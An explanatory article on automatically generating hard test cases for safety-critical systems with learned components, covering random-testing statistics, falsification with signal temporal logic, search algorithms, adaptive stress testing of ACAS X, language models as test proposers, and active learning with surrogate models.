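# Generating hard test cases for AI components with search, active learning and formal methods

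## What is a hard test case, and why not test at random?

An automatic emergency brake slows or stops a car when a collision is near and the driver has not reacted. Some of these brakes rely on a camera and a neural network, a program that learns from example pictures instead of following rules written by an engineer. Such a network can interpret almost every picture correctly and still miss a car in a few unusual ones, and some of those misses end in a crash. A hard test case is a situation in which such a system fails or nearly fails. Engineers want to find these cases before the system goes into use. Because the cases are rare, researchers have developed methods to generate them automatically.

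Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, modelled a brake of this kind in a simulator, a program that computes how a vehicle and its surroundings change over time. Radar measures the distance to any obstacle within 30 metres. Beyond that range, the brake depends on the network to report whether the camera picture contains a car. The system under test consists of the vehicle, the brake controller and the sensors, and the network is its learned component. Each run of the simulator needs a scenario, which is one complete test situation. Here, a scenario consists of a starting speed of up to 40 mph, a distance of up to 60 metres to a stationary car, and a camera picture. After each run, a rule called an oracle decides whether the test passed or failed. The oracle in this study checked only that the distance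 to the other car stayed above zero.

In one failing scenario, the vehicle started at 25 mph with another car 40 metres ahead in the middle of the road. The picture was dark, the network did not recognise the car, and the vehicle hit it. When the car was 45 metres ahead and the starting speed was the same, the network's mistake did no harm. The vehicle also hit the car when it started at 27 mph from 45 metres away, but it no longer did so when Dreossi and colleagues moved the car sideways, because the network then recognised it. They also found a picture in which a second network missed a car less than five metres away, but this did not affect braking, because the brake uses only radar at that distance.

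A mistake by the learned component therefore differs from a failure of the system, and the oracle must be defined to count one or the other. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, argue for judging the whole system. It is very hard to write down exactly what a network that tells humans from other objects should do with every possible picture, but easy to write a rule that a vehicle must keep a minimum distance from any object while it moves, which doesn't mention the network.

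### Verification and validation

Verification checks whether a system meets its stated requirements, while validation checks whether it does what it needs to do in use. The textbook writers Pezze and Young add that validation covers the requirements too, since a specification can misstate what people need.

A set of tests can show that a system meets its requirement and still leave open whether it is good enough to use. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes an open-source emergency brake for pedestrians, again with radar, a camera network and a simulator. Its main requirement was to start braking if and only if a collision with a pedestrian was imminent. In 25 scenarios with a pedestrian on a collision course, the system always started braking at the first possible camera frame. It met the requirement but still hit the pedestrian in two of the scenarios.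 In one, the pedestrian began 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second; in the other, the pedestrian began 15 metres away. Whether that record is good enough for country roads is a question for validation.

The words "only if" in that requirement also matter, because the requirement determines what counts as hard. They forbid ghost braking, where the car brakes sharply for something that is not a pedestrian. Borg and colleagues judged that a driver would have no chance to counteract it. A test generator whose oracle checks only for collisions would pass every run with ghost braking in it.

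The meaning of "verification" varies between fields. In the automotive standard ISO 21448, as Borg and colleagues summarise it, verification means testing hazardous scenarios that engineers already know, while validation means searching for unknown ones and estimating how likely a driver is to meet them. Formal-methods researchers usually use "verification" more strictly, to mean a mathematical proof that covers every possible input. A single counterexample, an input shown to violate a requirement, proves that the system does not meet it, but passed tests prove that it does only if they cover every possible input. Tests cannot do this for the first brake described above, because a colour picture of 1000 by 600 pixels can take 256 to the power of 1.8 million different values.

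### The arithmetic of random testing

Random testing draws each scenario independently from a fixed distribution, without using earlier results. Guided testing uses earlier results, or knowledge of the system, to choose the next test. Random testing is simple and can be spread across any number of computers, and the expected number of tests needed to find a failure depends only on the probability that a single test finds one.

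Suppose each random test fails with probability p. The first failure then takes 1/p tests on average, and the chance that n tests all pass is (1 − p)^n. If all n tests pass, the 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that result had only a 5% chance, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For small p, this bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

If a component fails with probability 1 in 100,000 per test and each simulation lasts one minute, the first failure takes 100,000 minutes on average, or 69 days on one computer. Showing with 95% confidence that the probability is no higher than 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 tests without a failure, or 208 days. One day of testing gives 1,440 runs, with about a 1.4% chance of at least one failure. If all of them pass, the tester can conclude with the same confidence only that the probability is no higher than about 1 in 480. Estimating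 the probability takes even longer, because the relative standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of failures observed, and reducing it to 10% takes about 100 failures.

| Failure probability per test | Average time to first failure | Failure-free time for a 95% bound at that level | Time to measure it to about 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 hour 40 minutes | 5 hours | 7 days |
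| 1 in 1,000 | 17 hours | 50 hours | 69 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 69 days | 208 days | 19 years |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 19 years | 57 years | 1,900 years |

(All times assume one-minute tests on one computer.)

The top rows show that random testing is often good enough. A system that fails once in a hundred random tests does not need a clever search to find its failures. The formulas depend only on p, not on the number of parameters in a scenario or the number of possible pictures. A hundred computers would cut the 208 days to about two. But every retraining of the network produces a new system, and the old failure-free runs do not simply carry over to it.

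For the most critical systems, no amount of hardware makes enough random testing possible. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered software with a constant failure rate and an observer with no prior opinion about that rate. After t failure-free hours, the observer should give even odds that the software will run for another t hours without failing. Civil aviation often quotes a requirement of fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Even odds of lasting that long would require a billion failure-free hours of testing first, or about 114,000 years. A strong prior belief in the software shortens the test, but most of the confidence then comes from that belief. Littlewood and Strigini accept that their way of representing ignorance is open to dispute, but argue that changing it would not remove a shortfall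 of several orders of magnitude.

The value of p depends on both the system and the distribution. In one of the test sets for the pedestrian brake, the network missed 191 of about 135,000 pedestrians, or 0.14%. Of those misses, 169 came from just 778 pictures in which something partly hid the pedestrian. If such pictures made up a tenth of the set, the same network would miss about 2.2% of pedestrians, roughly fifteen times the original rate.

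Those figures also show why guided testing can be worthwhile. A tester finds about one miss in 700 pictures when drawing from the whole set of pedestrian pictures, but one in fewer than five when drawing only partly hidden pedestrians. Borg and colleagues had chosen in advance to check hidden pedestrians separately, whereas a guided method has to use some of its tests to discover such a group. Discovery also depends on failures lying close together, or on near-failures that lead towards them. Littlewood and Strigini warn that software often lacks this property because its failures come from specific, non-obvious combinations of events rather than from too much of some recognisable stress. Where failures are scattered without any pattern, earlier results cannot guide a search.

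### Three aims

People who generate hard tests may want to find any failure, map where failures begin, or estimate how often they occur. These aims are easy to confuse, and a method built for one can work badly for another.

Falsification is the search for any input that makes a system violate a formally stated requirement. Here a hard test is one the system fails, and the search ends when it finds one. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, cover methods that need only the inputs and outputs of a software-controlled machine. They describe random search for rare counterexamples as inefficient or even intractable. The usual remedy is to score how close each run came to failing, for example with the robustness score of a formal requirement. They treat the search for the most likely failure as a separate task,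 which also needs a model of how probable each disturbance is. Both kinds of search tend to settle on one failure, such as the most severe or the most likely, and leave the others unexplored, as *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) points out, though this may not matter to an engineer looking for a bug to fix.

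When the goal is to map the boundary between passing and failing, a hard case is one where a small change would reverse the verdict, and a narrow pass is as useful as a narrow failure. The two runs at 25 mph, one from 40 metres and one from 45, are both hard cases in this sense. Dreossi and colleagues made a rough map for their brake by simulating it first with an imaginary network that was always right and then with one that was always wrong. Some starting speeds and distances were safe with the first network and unsafe with the second, and only in that region could a mistake by the real network cause a collision. Testing the camera outside that region would not have helped to check this requirement. Maps like this can show where a system is safe to operate, which a single counterexample cannot do.

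An estimate of how often failures occur depends on how often each situation arises in real use, which is called the operational distribution. Likely failures matter most to this estimate, and a severe crash in a situation that almost never arises adds almost nothing. Testing at random from the operational distribution gives the estimate directly but slowly. Guided testing doesn't give it, because if a search produces 40 failures in 1,000 tests, the 4% is the failure rate among the tests the search chose and can't be used as the failure rate on the road. Littlewood and Strigini made a similar point about stress testing of software, which they considered more useful for debugging than for measuring dependability. The main solution is importance sampling, which draws rare cases more often than they occur and weights the results to correct for it.

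*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) argues that estimation can serve the other purposes too, because a method that learns how failures are distributed also finds individual failures and can identify the most likely of them. The argument is fair when a good model of the operational distribution exists. Plain falsification doesn't need one, which is an advantage early in development, when nobody yet knows how often each situation will occur.

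### Where the methods came from

Programmers were already testing programs with random inputs in the 1950s, sometimes using punched cards pulled from the rubbish. In 1988 Barton Miller set his students at the University of Wisconsin a project called "fuzz", and their random data crashed between a quarter and a third of the UNIX utilities they tried. Their oracle was simply whether a program crashed or hung. Later fuzzers were guided, which meant they kept the inputs that reached new parts of the code and altered them further. Search-based software engineering, which developed separately, treats the choice of test inputs as an optimisation problem. Webb Miller and David Spooner applied this idea to numerical programs in 1976, and Mark Harman and Bryan Jones named the field in 2001. Researchers in control engineering introduced requirements written in formal logic, with the tools Breach in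 2010 and S-TaLiRo in 2011. Dreossi and colleagues, among others, extended falsification to systems with learned components. *Algorithms for Validation*, a recent textbook by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, treats falsification, the estimation of failure probability and formal methods within one framework.

Because these methods come from different fields, the term "active learning" has two meanings. In machine learning, it means fitting a model to the results so far and using it to choose the next input to try. For the emergency brake, the model might predict how close the car will come to a collision from its starting speed and distance. Formal-methods researchers use the same term, or the less ambiguous "automata learning", for building a finite-state model of a system from its responses to chosen queries. For the brake, this would mean feeding in sequences of inputs and working out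 from the responses how the controller moves between its safe, warning, braking and collision-mitigation modes.

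## How does a search turn a written requirement into a failing input?

Falsification starts from a written requirement and a description of the permitted tests. The tool simulates one test, scores how close the run came to violating the requirement, and uses that score to choose the next test.

A simulated car with an automatic transmission is a public benchmark simple enough to follow through every step. Its inputs are the throttle and the brake, and its outputs are the car's speed, the engine speed and the selected gear. Research groups use it in ARCH-COMP, a yearly contest between falsification tools. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) gives the contest's rules and requirements. The car has no learned component, but the method needs only inputs and outputs, and the contest also includes a levitating magnet and a steam condenser with neural-network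 controllers.

### Writing down the space of tests

The simplest description of the permitted tests is a range for each parameter. In the contest's model of an F-16 that must avoid hitting the ground, a test sets three starting angles: a roll of 36 to 51 degrees, a pitch of −72 to −63 degrees and a yaw of −67.5 to −22.5 degrees. The search covers only these ranges, so it would miss a dangerous starting position with a roll of 60 degrees.

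Throttle and brake are harder to describe because they change during a run. A 50-second signal with a new value every 0.01 seconds contains 5,000 numbers. Testers therefore choose values at a few control points and interpolate between them. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) describes a complete test with ten numbers, using seven evenly spaced control points for the throttle, each between 0 and 100, and three for the brake, each between 0 and 325.

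Ten numbers cannot represent a quick tap on the brake. In practice, this limit often matters less than expected. *Fast Falsification of Hybrid Systems using Probabilistically Adaptive Input* (2018) builds its method on the observation that simple, coarse signals usually either cause a failure at once or need only small changes to do so. But the signal format can determine how hard a failure is to find. One contest requirement forbids the car from leaving first gear within 2.5 seconds of entering it. Random testing found a violation in one of ten attempts when teams could choose the shape of the signals, and in all ten when the signals had to be piecewise constant, probably because sudden jumps in the throttle force quick gear changes.

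Independent ranges describe a street scene badly, because cars have to be on roads and in sensible positions relative to one another. Fremont and Yue (2018), in *Scenic*, introduced a programming language for describing such scenes. A Scenic program defines a probability distribution over scenes, and each run generates one scene. About 20 lines are enough for bumper-to-bumper traffic. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) explains that such a program might specify how the gaps between cars vary and leave the location uniformly random over all three-lane roads in a city. The programmer can add hard constraints, which every scene must satisfy, and soft constraints, which hold only with a certain probability.

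Later versions of Scenic also describe how things move. A program in *A Customizable Dynamic Scenario Modeling and Data Generation Platform for Autonomous Driving* (2020) models a badly parked car that pulls out in front of the vehicle under test. The parked car's behaviour depends on a trigger distance between the two. The vehicle under test follows its lane and switches to collision avoidance when any object comes within a safety distance. Scenic randomly fills in any details the program leaves open, and *David vs. Goliath* (2025) shows four different simulations from one script.

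A Scenic program can generate random tests directly, or a search algorithm can choose the values it would otherwise sample at random. The program's author sets the probabilities, so they match the operational distribution only if the author had data on real traffic and used it.

### Scoring a run

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time. Its basic statements are comparisons such as "speed is below 120". The words "not", "and", "or", "always" and "eventually" combine them, and the last two come with a time window. For any run, a requirement in STL is either true or false.

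True or false is too little for a search, because a thousand passed tests would all look the same. The robustness score replaces the verdict with a number, which is positive if the run satisfies the requirement and negative if it violates it. The tool computes the number from the inside of the formula outwards:

| Part of the requirement | Its robustness score |
|---|---|
| A quantity is below a limit at one moment | The limit minus the quantity |
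| Not A | The score of A with its sign reversed |
| A and B | The smaller of the two scores |
| A or B | The larger of the two scores |
| Always A, within a time window | The smallest score of A in the window |
| Eventually A, within a time window | The largest score of A in the window |

An "always" requirement uses the minimum because one bad moment is enough to break it, while an "or" requirement uses the maximum because it fails only when both of its parts fail.

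The simplest requirement in the benchmark is that speed stays below 120 during the first 20 seconds. The score is 120 minus the peak speed in that window. A peak of 112 gives a score of 8, and a peak of 121 gives −1, which makes the run a counterexample.

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues report two runs that fall narrowly on either side of the requirement. With no braking and full throttle at the first three control points, but none afterwards, the car reached 119.6 within the window and scored about 0.4. It exceeded 120 shortly after the window closed, which the requirement allows. With full throttle at all seven control points, it reached 120.2 within the window and scored about −0.2. The inputs differ only at the control points from 25 seconds onwards, after the window has closed, but the speeds differ within the window because the interpolated throttle in the first run starts to fall at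 about 17 seconds.

### Where the score misleads

Another requirement in the benchmark is that if engine speed stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds, the car's speed must stay below 35 for the first 4 seconds. STL treats "if A, then B" as "not A, or B", so the score is the larger of the scores for "not A" and "B".

Suppose engine speed peaks at 3,400 and the car's speed at 33. The condition on the engine scores 3,000 − 3,400 = −400, and reversing the sign gives 400. The condition on the car scores 35 − 33 = 2. The run's score is the larger number, 400, which does not reflect that the car came within 2 of its limit. A run with the same engine speed in which the car reached only 10 would also score 400.

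This is the scale problem, which arises when a requirement combines quantities with such different ranges that one hides the other's effect on the score. In the example, the car's speed has no effect until the engine's peak speed falls below 3,002, so until then the search can improve the score only by lowering engine speed. To violate the requirement, the car must gain speed early while its engine turns slowly. Closing the throttle lowers engine speed but usually slows the car too, so the search can move away from a failure while its score improves.

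The falsification tool ForeSee avoids comparing the two numbers. According to Khandait and colleagues, it picks parts of the formula to measure as numbers and treats the rest as true or false. For the requirement above, it could measure the car's margin of 2 and check only whether the engine stayed below 3,000. A run that reaches 34 would then count as better than one that reaches 33.

Some choices of parts work better than others, but the better ones aren't known in advance, so ForeSee uses a tree search to look for them. The search goes down through the structure of the formula, selects a sequence of parts, and runs a numerical optimiser on them for a few rounds. Choices that lead to lower scores get more of the later simulations, but the search still tries the others occasionally. Some simulations therefore go into choices that turn out to be useless. In the 2026 contest, ForeSee needed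 108 simulations on average to violate this requirement, and random testing needed 157 with the same kind of input signal.

Requirements on the gears are difficult for a different reason. A gear is a whole number, so the score stays at a fixed level, such as 0.5, over large regions of inputs and then drops suddenly. Within such a region, the score can't guide the search.

One remedy is to add a second score by hand. ATheNA, another tool in the contest, computes a weighted average of the robustness score and a function an engineer writes for the particular system. For the first-gear requirement, its developers gave the robustness score a weight of zero. Their own function favours a throttle of 35%, then 0%, then 50% at the first three control points, together with heavy braking. They derived it by reverse-engineering the car model. The engineer needs a good idea of what a failure looks like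 before the search begins, and engineers rarely have one for a large neural network.

### What a search algorithm does with the score

Simulated annealing, CMA-ES and genetic algorithms are common ways to choose the next test. All three stop when a score falls below zero or the simulation budget runs out.

Simulated annealing works on one test at a time. It starts with ten random numbers for throttle and brake, changes them slightly and simulates the result. If the score falls, the new test replaces the old one. If the score rises, the new test replaces the old one with probability exp(−rise/T). The temperature T starts high and falls during the search. Suppose the current test scores 8 and the new one scores 10. The algorithm accepts the worse test with a probability of 61% at a temperature of 4, and about 2% at a temperature of 0.5.

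Accepting worse tests early in the search lets the algorithm escape a dead end, meaning a test that every small change makes worse although a quite different test would fail. Late in the search, it stays in whichever dead end it has reached. On a flat region, where the score never rises, it accepts every change and wanders at random. The temperature also has to suit the size of the scores. At a temperature of 4, which is reasonable for margins in car speed, the algorithm has less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of accepting a rise of 40 revolutions per minute.

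CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) draws a batch of tests from a bell-shaped distribution over the parameters, typically ten tests when there are ten parameters. It simulates them, ranks them by score and moves the centre of the distribution towards the best half. It also stretches the distribution in the directions in which recent steps brought improvement. The steps grow when successive moves point in the same direction and shrink when they cancel out. On the 120 requirement, the better tests in each batch tend to have more throttle and less brake, so the distribution moves that way and lengthens along the line on which the early throttle values rise together.

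CMA-ES uses only the ranking, so scores of 3 and 4 in a batch have the same effect as 300 and 400. That removes the trouble with temperature but doesn't solve the scale problem, because the formula discards the smaller margin before the tests are ranked. CMA-ES gets stuck when its distribution shrinks around a dead end. The usual remedy, which Anne Auger and Nikolaus Hansen proposed in 2005, is to restart with a larger batch. On a flat region all tests tie, so the ranking carries no information. ForeSee offers only CMA-ES because its developers found that it outperformed the other optimisers they tried.

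A genetic algorithm keeps a population of tests and creates new ones from them. It picks two parents, favoring those with low scores, copies some numbers from one and the rest from the other, and changes a few at random. The new tests then replace the worst ones. Suppose one parent has full throttle throughout but also brakes, while another has little throttle and never brakes. Each may be a poor test on its own, but a child that takes its seven throttle values from the first and its three brake values from the second is the counterexample described earlier.

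Recombination works well when parts of a test are good independently of each other. If a failure needs several values to match, such as a throttle change timed to a braking pulse, mixing two parents tends to break the match. Genetic algorithms also get stuck when the population fills with near-copies of one good test, because recombining them produces little new and progress then depends mostly on random changes. Making more random changes delays this but spoils good tests more often.

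When the budget runs out without a failure, the lowest score so far is only the closest call that this particular search came across.

### Searching over sequences of disturbances

The methods so far fix the whole test before the simulation starts. Another approach builds the test one step at a time. This suits systems whose failures develop through a series of events, because the search can reuse a promising beginning and vary only what follows.

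Adaptive stress testing, a method of this kind, looks for the most likely failure, which is often a more useful target than the most severe one. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adaptive Stress Testing* that an oncoming car can always swerve into one's lane at the last moment, and that a collision nobody could have avoided teaches little about the system. The method needs the probabilities of the disturbances, which are anything random in the surroundings, such as a gust of wind or a pilot's decision to turn.

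The search is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to make choices that earn a high total reward. Here the choices are disturbances. The reward has three parts:

- At every step, the search receives the logarithm of the probability density of the disturbance it chose, so unlikely disturbances cost more.
- If the run ends in a failure, the search receives a fixed reward that is zero or more.
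- If the run ends without a failure, the search loses the miss distance, a measure of how far the run was from failing.

Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so among runs that fail, the one with the highest total is the most likely. The miss distance guides the search towards its first failure, as the robustness score does in falsification. The total doesn't depend on how badly a run fails, so after the first failure the search looks only for more likely ones. This works only if the gap in score between a failure and a near miss outweighs the penalty for unlikely disturbances. In one of the failures that Lee and colleagues found, the density of the whole sequence was 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸, whose natural logarithm is about −40. If the search measures distance in feet, a run that misses by 600 feet loses 600 from its total, so it ranks far below even this very unlikely failure.

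Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of a possible collision and instructs them to climb, descend or hold their vertical speed. The US Federal Aviation Administration was developing it to replace an older system, TCAS. They counted a near mid-air collision as a failure, meaning that two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. The disturbances were the pilots' own manoeuvres, drawn from a statistical model based on radar data from across US airspace. Simulated pilots obeyed the first instruction after five seconds and each later one after three.

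The team received ACAS X as a compiled program whose internal state they could not see or set, so they controlled the simulator's random number generator instead. At each step, the search chooses a seed, a number that determines which random disturbances the simulator draws during the next second. The same sequence of seeds always reproduces the same flight, so the search can return to any earlier point by replaying the seeds from the start.

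The algorithm, a Monte Carlo tree search, stores these sequences as a tree. In each round it starts at the root and picks seeds that have led to high rewards, with a bonus for seeds it has seldom tried. Sometimes it adds a new random seed instead. When it leaves the known part of the tree, it finishes the flight with random seeds, then updates the value of every choice along the way. Neighbouring seeds produce unrelated disturbances, so the search can't improve a seed by adjusting it slightly, as simulated annealing would adjust a throttle value, and can only estimate which opening sequences are worth continuing.

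For encounters between two aircraft, the search ran 2,000 rounds from each of 100 starting positions and found a near mid-air collision from 18 of them. With three aircraft and 1,000 rounds per starting position, it found a near mid-air collision from 25 of 100. These figures measure how often the search succeeded, not how often accidents happen. In direct simulation of almost six million encounters, the estimated probability of a near mid-air collision was about 1.7 in 10,000 for a later prototype.

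Lee and colleagues also compared the tree search with Monte Carlo sampling, which here means simulating the same encounters with random disturbances. They gave both methods the same computing time on a laptop, rather than the same number of simulations, because the tree search spends some of its time on bookkeeping. Across 100 encounters between two aircraft, Monte Carlo sampling found no near mid-air collisions at any of the time limits tested, while the tree search found more as the limit grew. (The 18 in 100 comes from the separate run with a fixed number of rounds.) The comparison accounts for computing time, but it doesn't show which part of the tree search made it do better. Monte Carlo sampling doesn't use the miss distance, and a simpler search that did might also have beaten it.

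Some of the failures were more informative than others. In one, two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot reacted, so the aircraft told to climb was by then the lower one and climbed towards the other. In another, each of three aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two, and all three were told to fly at the same vertical rate. The developers already knew of this flaw, which comes from coordinating aircraft in pairs, and were working on it. Other failures occurred only when a pilot suddenly accelerated towards a passing aircraft. Lee and colleagues judged these to be even rarer than their model implied, because the simulator left out the early traffic alerts that make pilots aware of each other. The failure that the search identifies as most likely is therefore the most likely only under the model of disturbances.

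An extension of the method looks for failures of one system that another avoids. It runs the same encounter in two simulators, one with each system, and rewards flights in which the first system fails and the second keeps the aircraft far apart. Lee and colleagues searched from 2,700 starting positions and kept the ten highest-scoring flights from each. They found 28 flights, from 10 starting positions, in which ACAS X failed and TCAS did not. They found 39, from 22 starting positions, in which TCAS failed and ACAS X did not. The result agrees with earlier studies that found ACAS X safer by direct sampling. The 28 flights are probably more useful to an engineer than the totals, since they show where ACAS X, the replacement, is weaker. In several of them, aircraft were climbing or descending fast, and ACAS X, which warns later to reduce unnecessary alarms, left too little time to react.

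### Language models as proposers of tests

The algorithms above treat a test as a list of numbers and ignore what each number represents. CMA-ES works the same way whether the first parameter is a throttle or a temperature. A person who reads "speed must stay below 120" would press the accelerator in the first test, and a language model can use the words in the same way.

GLLMPro, a tool that entered the contest in 2026, puts a language model in the place of the search algorithm. Khandait and colleagues describe its loop:

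1. The tool writes a prompt that contains the requirement, the names and limits of the inputs, and the tests so far with their robustness scores.
2. The language model, a version of GPT-5 from 2025, replies with up to eight new tests. For each one it gives a short reason and names the earlier test, if any, on which it is based.
3. A validity check discards tests that are malformed, break the limits or repeat an earlier test.
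4. The simulator runs the remaining tests, and the tool adds their scores to the history for the next prompt.

The validity check is needed because a language model, unlike an ordinary optimiser, can return an invalid test. Discarded proposals do not count towards the limit of 1,500 simulations, so the contest's figures do not include the computation used to generate them. The simulator and the STL formula determine whether each test passes, so a valid but unsuccessful proposal wastes a simulation but cannot create a false counterexample.

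Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues built a separate tool on the same principle, which proposes one test at a time, and measured how much the requirement's wording helps. When the prompt contained only numbered inputs and scores, a small model, GPT-5 nano, needed 25 simulations on average to break the 120 limit and failed in one attempt out of ten. When the prompt also contained the requirement and the names of the signals, the model succeeded in every attempt and needed 1.4 simulations on average. For the requirement with the scale problem, they also added the speeds during each run and the moment that determined the score. This reduced the average from 43 simulations to 10, and the failed attempts from three in ten to none. The wording makes clear that, to violate the requirement, the engine must stay slow while the car gains speed early, even when the score doesn't reflect this.

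Part of this advantage may be specific to the benchmark. The car model has been public since 2015, so a language model's training data may include papers about it. A test with misleading signal names, or with an unpublished system, would help separate reasoning about the words from memory of the benchmark.

The method is weaker when the names are uninformative. On two of the gear requirements, where the score is flat, the stronger GPT-5 mini found no violation in ten attempts of up to 100 simulations each. On the neural-network controller for the levitating magnet, it succeeded in one of ten attempts, although random testing with a larger budget needed only 39 simulations on average. Each round on the car model took 82 seconds on average, most of it presumably waiting for the language model, so the method is useful mainly when each simulation is slow.

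## How does active learning choose the next test?

Simulated annealing and genetic algorithms discard most earlier runs, whereas active learning fits a model to all of them. Discarding runs hardly matters when a simulation takes a second, but when it takes an hour, a model that uses every earlier run can be worth the effort of fitting it.

The tester runs a few tests, often random ones, and fits a surrogate model to their scores. The surrogate approximates the system under test but takes less compute to run. A selection rule then ranks thousands of untried tests using only the surrogate's predictions. The tester runs the top-ranked test on the simulator, adds its score to the data and refits the surrogate. This repeats until the budget runs out or, in falsification, until a test fails.

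### Predicting the score of an untried test

The Gaussian process is a common surrogate. It predicts a score for every untried test and gives a standard deviation, which measures how uncertain the prediction is. It assumes that similar tests have similar scores. A formula called the kernel turns the distance between two tests into a correlation, which is close to 1 for nearly identical tests and close to 0 for very different ones.

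With only one completed run, the calculation is short. Let m and s be the mean and standard deviation that the model assigns to every test before any runs, y the score of the completed run, and r its correlation with an untried test. Then:

- predicted score = m + r(y − m)
- standard deviation = s√(1 − r²)

Suppose a car's speed must stay below 120, m is 5 and s is 4. The first run peaks at 123, so it scores −3. For an untried test with a correlation of 0.8, the predicted score is 5 + 0.8 × (−8) = −1.4, with a standard deviation of 2.4. For a test with a correlation of 0.1, the predicted score is 4.2 and the standard deviation is still almost 4. One run therefore changes the predictions for similar tests much more than for different ones. With more runs, the same calculation uses a table of the correlations between every pair of runs.

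The tester also has to choose how quickly the correlation falls with distance, or let the software estimate this from the data. If the correlation falls too slowly, the surrogate gives small standard deviations for tests unlike any the tester has run.

### Choosing between likely failures and uncertain tests

Suppose the surrogate gives the following predictions for three untried tests. The last two columns apply two different selection rules.

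| Test | Predicted score | Standard deviation | Mean minus two deviations | 1.96 deviations minus distance from zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 1 | 4 | −4.04 |
| B | 1 | 1.5 | −2 | 1.94 |
| C | −4 | 0.5 | −5 | −3.02 |

The rule for falsification picks the test with the lowest mean minus two standard deviations, which is C. Its predicted score is eight standard deviations below zero, so it will almost certainly fail, and badly. Without C, the rule would pick B because its score could plausibly be as low as −2, even though B will probably pass. Subtracting the deviations makes the search try uncertain tests. A rule that used only the predicted score would tend to keep testing close to the worst result found so far.

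C is a poor choice for mapping the boundary between passing and failing because its result is hardly in doubt. Brent Bryan and colleagues proposed the "straddle" rule for this task in 2005. It picks the test with the largest value of 1.96 standard deviations minus the predicted score's distance from zero. If the model is right, the true score has a 95% chance of lying within 1.96 standard deviations of the prediction, and the rule's value is positive only when this range includes zero. B's range runs from −1.94 to 3.94, and its chance of failing is about 25%. Running B reduces the uncertainty around it, so the rule next picks a test near another uncertain part of the boundary. Neither rule measures how often failures occur, although Part-X and Waymo's adaptive sampling use surrogates for that purpose.

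### Where a Gaussian process struggles

Both rules depend on realistic standard deviations. Where the score drops suddenly, as it does for requirements on gears, a Gaussian process with a typical kernel predicts a gradual change, so its predictions are wrong on both sides of the drop. The standard deviation doesn't reflect this error, because the formula above includes the distance to the completed run but not its score.

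A non-deterministic system can get a different score each time the same test is run. A Gaussian process can allow for this with a noise term, which leaves some uncertainty even about tests already run. The tester may then have to repeat tests near the pass/fail boundary many times, and has to decide what probability of failure counts as failing.

The surrogate predicts less well when tests have many parameters, because almost every untried test is then far from all the completed ones, and its correlations with them are close to zero. As a result, the surrogate gives nearly the same prediction, with nearly the same uncertainty, for almost every untried test.

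The time for an exact fit also grows with the cube of the number of runs, so doubling the runs makes fitting take eight times as long. For a million runs, the table of correlations would have a trillion entries and fill about eight terabytes. Approximate methods need less time and memory but lose some accuracy.

### Searching for boundaries underwater

Testing an unmanned underwater vehicle can involve all of these difficulties. In *Adaptive generation of challenging scenarios for testing and evaluation of autonomous vehicles*, Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues (2018) present a search for the boundaries between different kinds of outcome. The search is the core of the Range Adversarial Planning Tool (RAPT), which researchers at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory developed to help naval test engineers plan trials. Mullins (2018) gives the fullest account in *Adaptive Sampling Methods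 for Testing Autonomous Systems*.

In the simulated mission, the vehicle had to visit three survey areas in a set order and surface in a transmission area within a time window. It also had to avoid obstacles and a no-go area, and reach a recovery point before its battery ran out. Each run had one of four outcomes, depending on whether the vehicle completed the mission and whether it obeyed the safety rules. The control software used hand-written rules, not a learned component. The search needs only the outcome of each run, not a robustness score. Mullins argues that such scores are hard to design and require detailed knowledge of the mission.

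RAPT's search replaces the Gaussian process with a simpler calculation. For each untried test, it finds the nearest completed tests and multiplies how much their outcomes differ by their average distance from the untried test. For categorical outcomes, the difference is the share of pairs of neighbours that disagree. If three of five neighbours succeeded and two failed, six of the ten pairs disagree, which gives 0.6. At an average distance of 0.2, the product is 0.12, and at 0.05 it is 0.03. The search therefore favours areas where outcomes conflict and tests are sparse.

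The product is zero whenever all the neighbours have the same result, no matter how far away they are. Active learning may therefore miss a small pocket of failures inside a large region of successes unless one of the early random tests lands in it.

Mullins compared the search with other methods on artificial functions whose boundaries he knew exactly. One baseline was a Sobol sequence, which spreads tests evenly without using their results. Another was LOLA-Voronoi, an established active-learning method designed to make its surrogate accurate everywhere. He also tried a Gaussian process with a test-selection rule that favoured steep slopes and high uncertainty.

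| Method | Tests to converge, two parameters | Tests to converge, three parameters | Computing time for 3,000 tests, three parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sobol sequence | 1,100 | 26,200 | 0.2 seconds |
| LOLA-Voronoi | 960 | no figure | 246 seconds |
| Gaussian process | 600 | 21,300 | 33 seconds |
| Nearest neighbours | 500 | 12,100 | 2 seconds |

The nearest-neighbour search needed slightly less than half as many tests as the Sobol sequence, with either two or three parameters. But adding the third parameter multiplied the number of tests by about 24 for both methods, a much larger effect than the choice of method.

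Parameters that have no effect on the outcome are a particular problem because they make similar tests look far apart. When Mullins added up to ten of them, the share of tests that landed near a boundary fell by about 90%, and the search did little better than the Sobol sequence. He then fitted decision trees to the results to measure how strongly each parameter affected the outcome, and shrank distances along the parameters that had little effect. With this change, the share fell by only about 15%.

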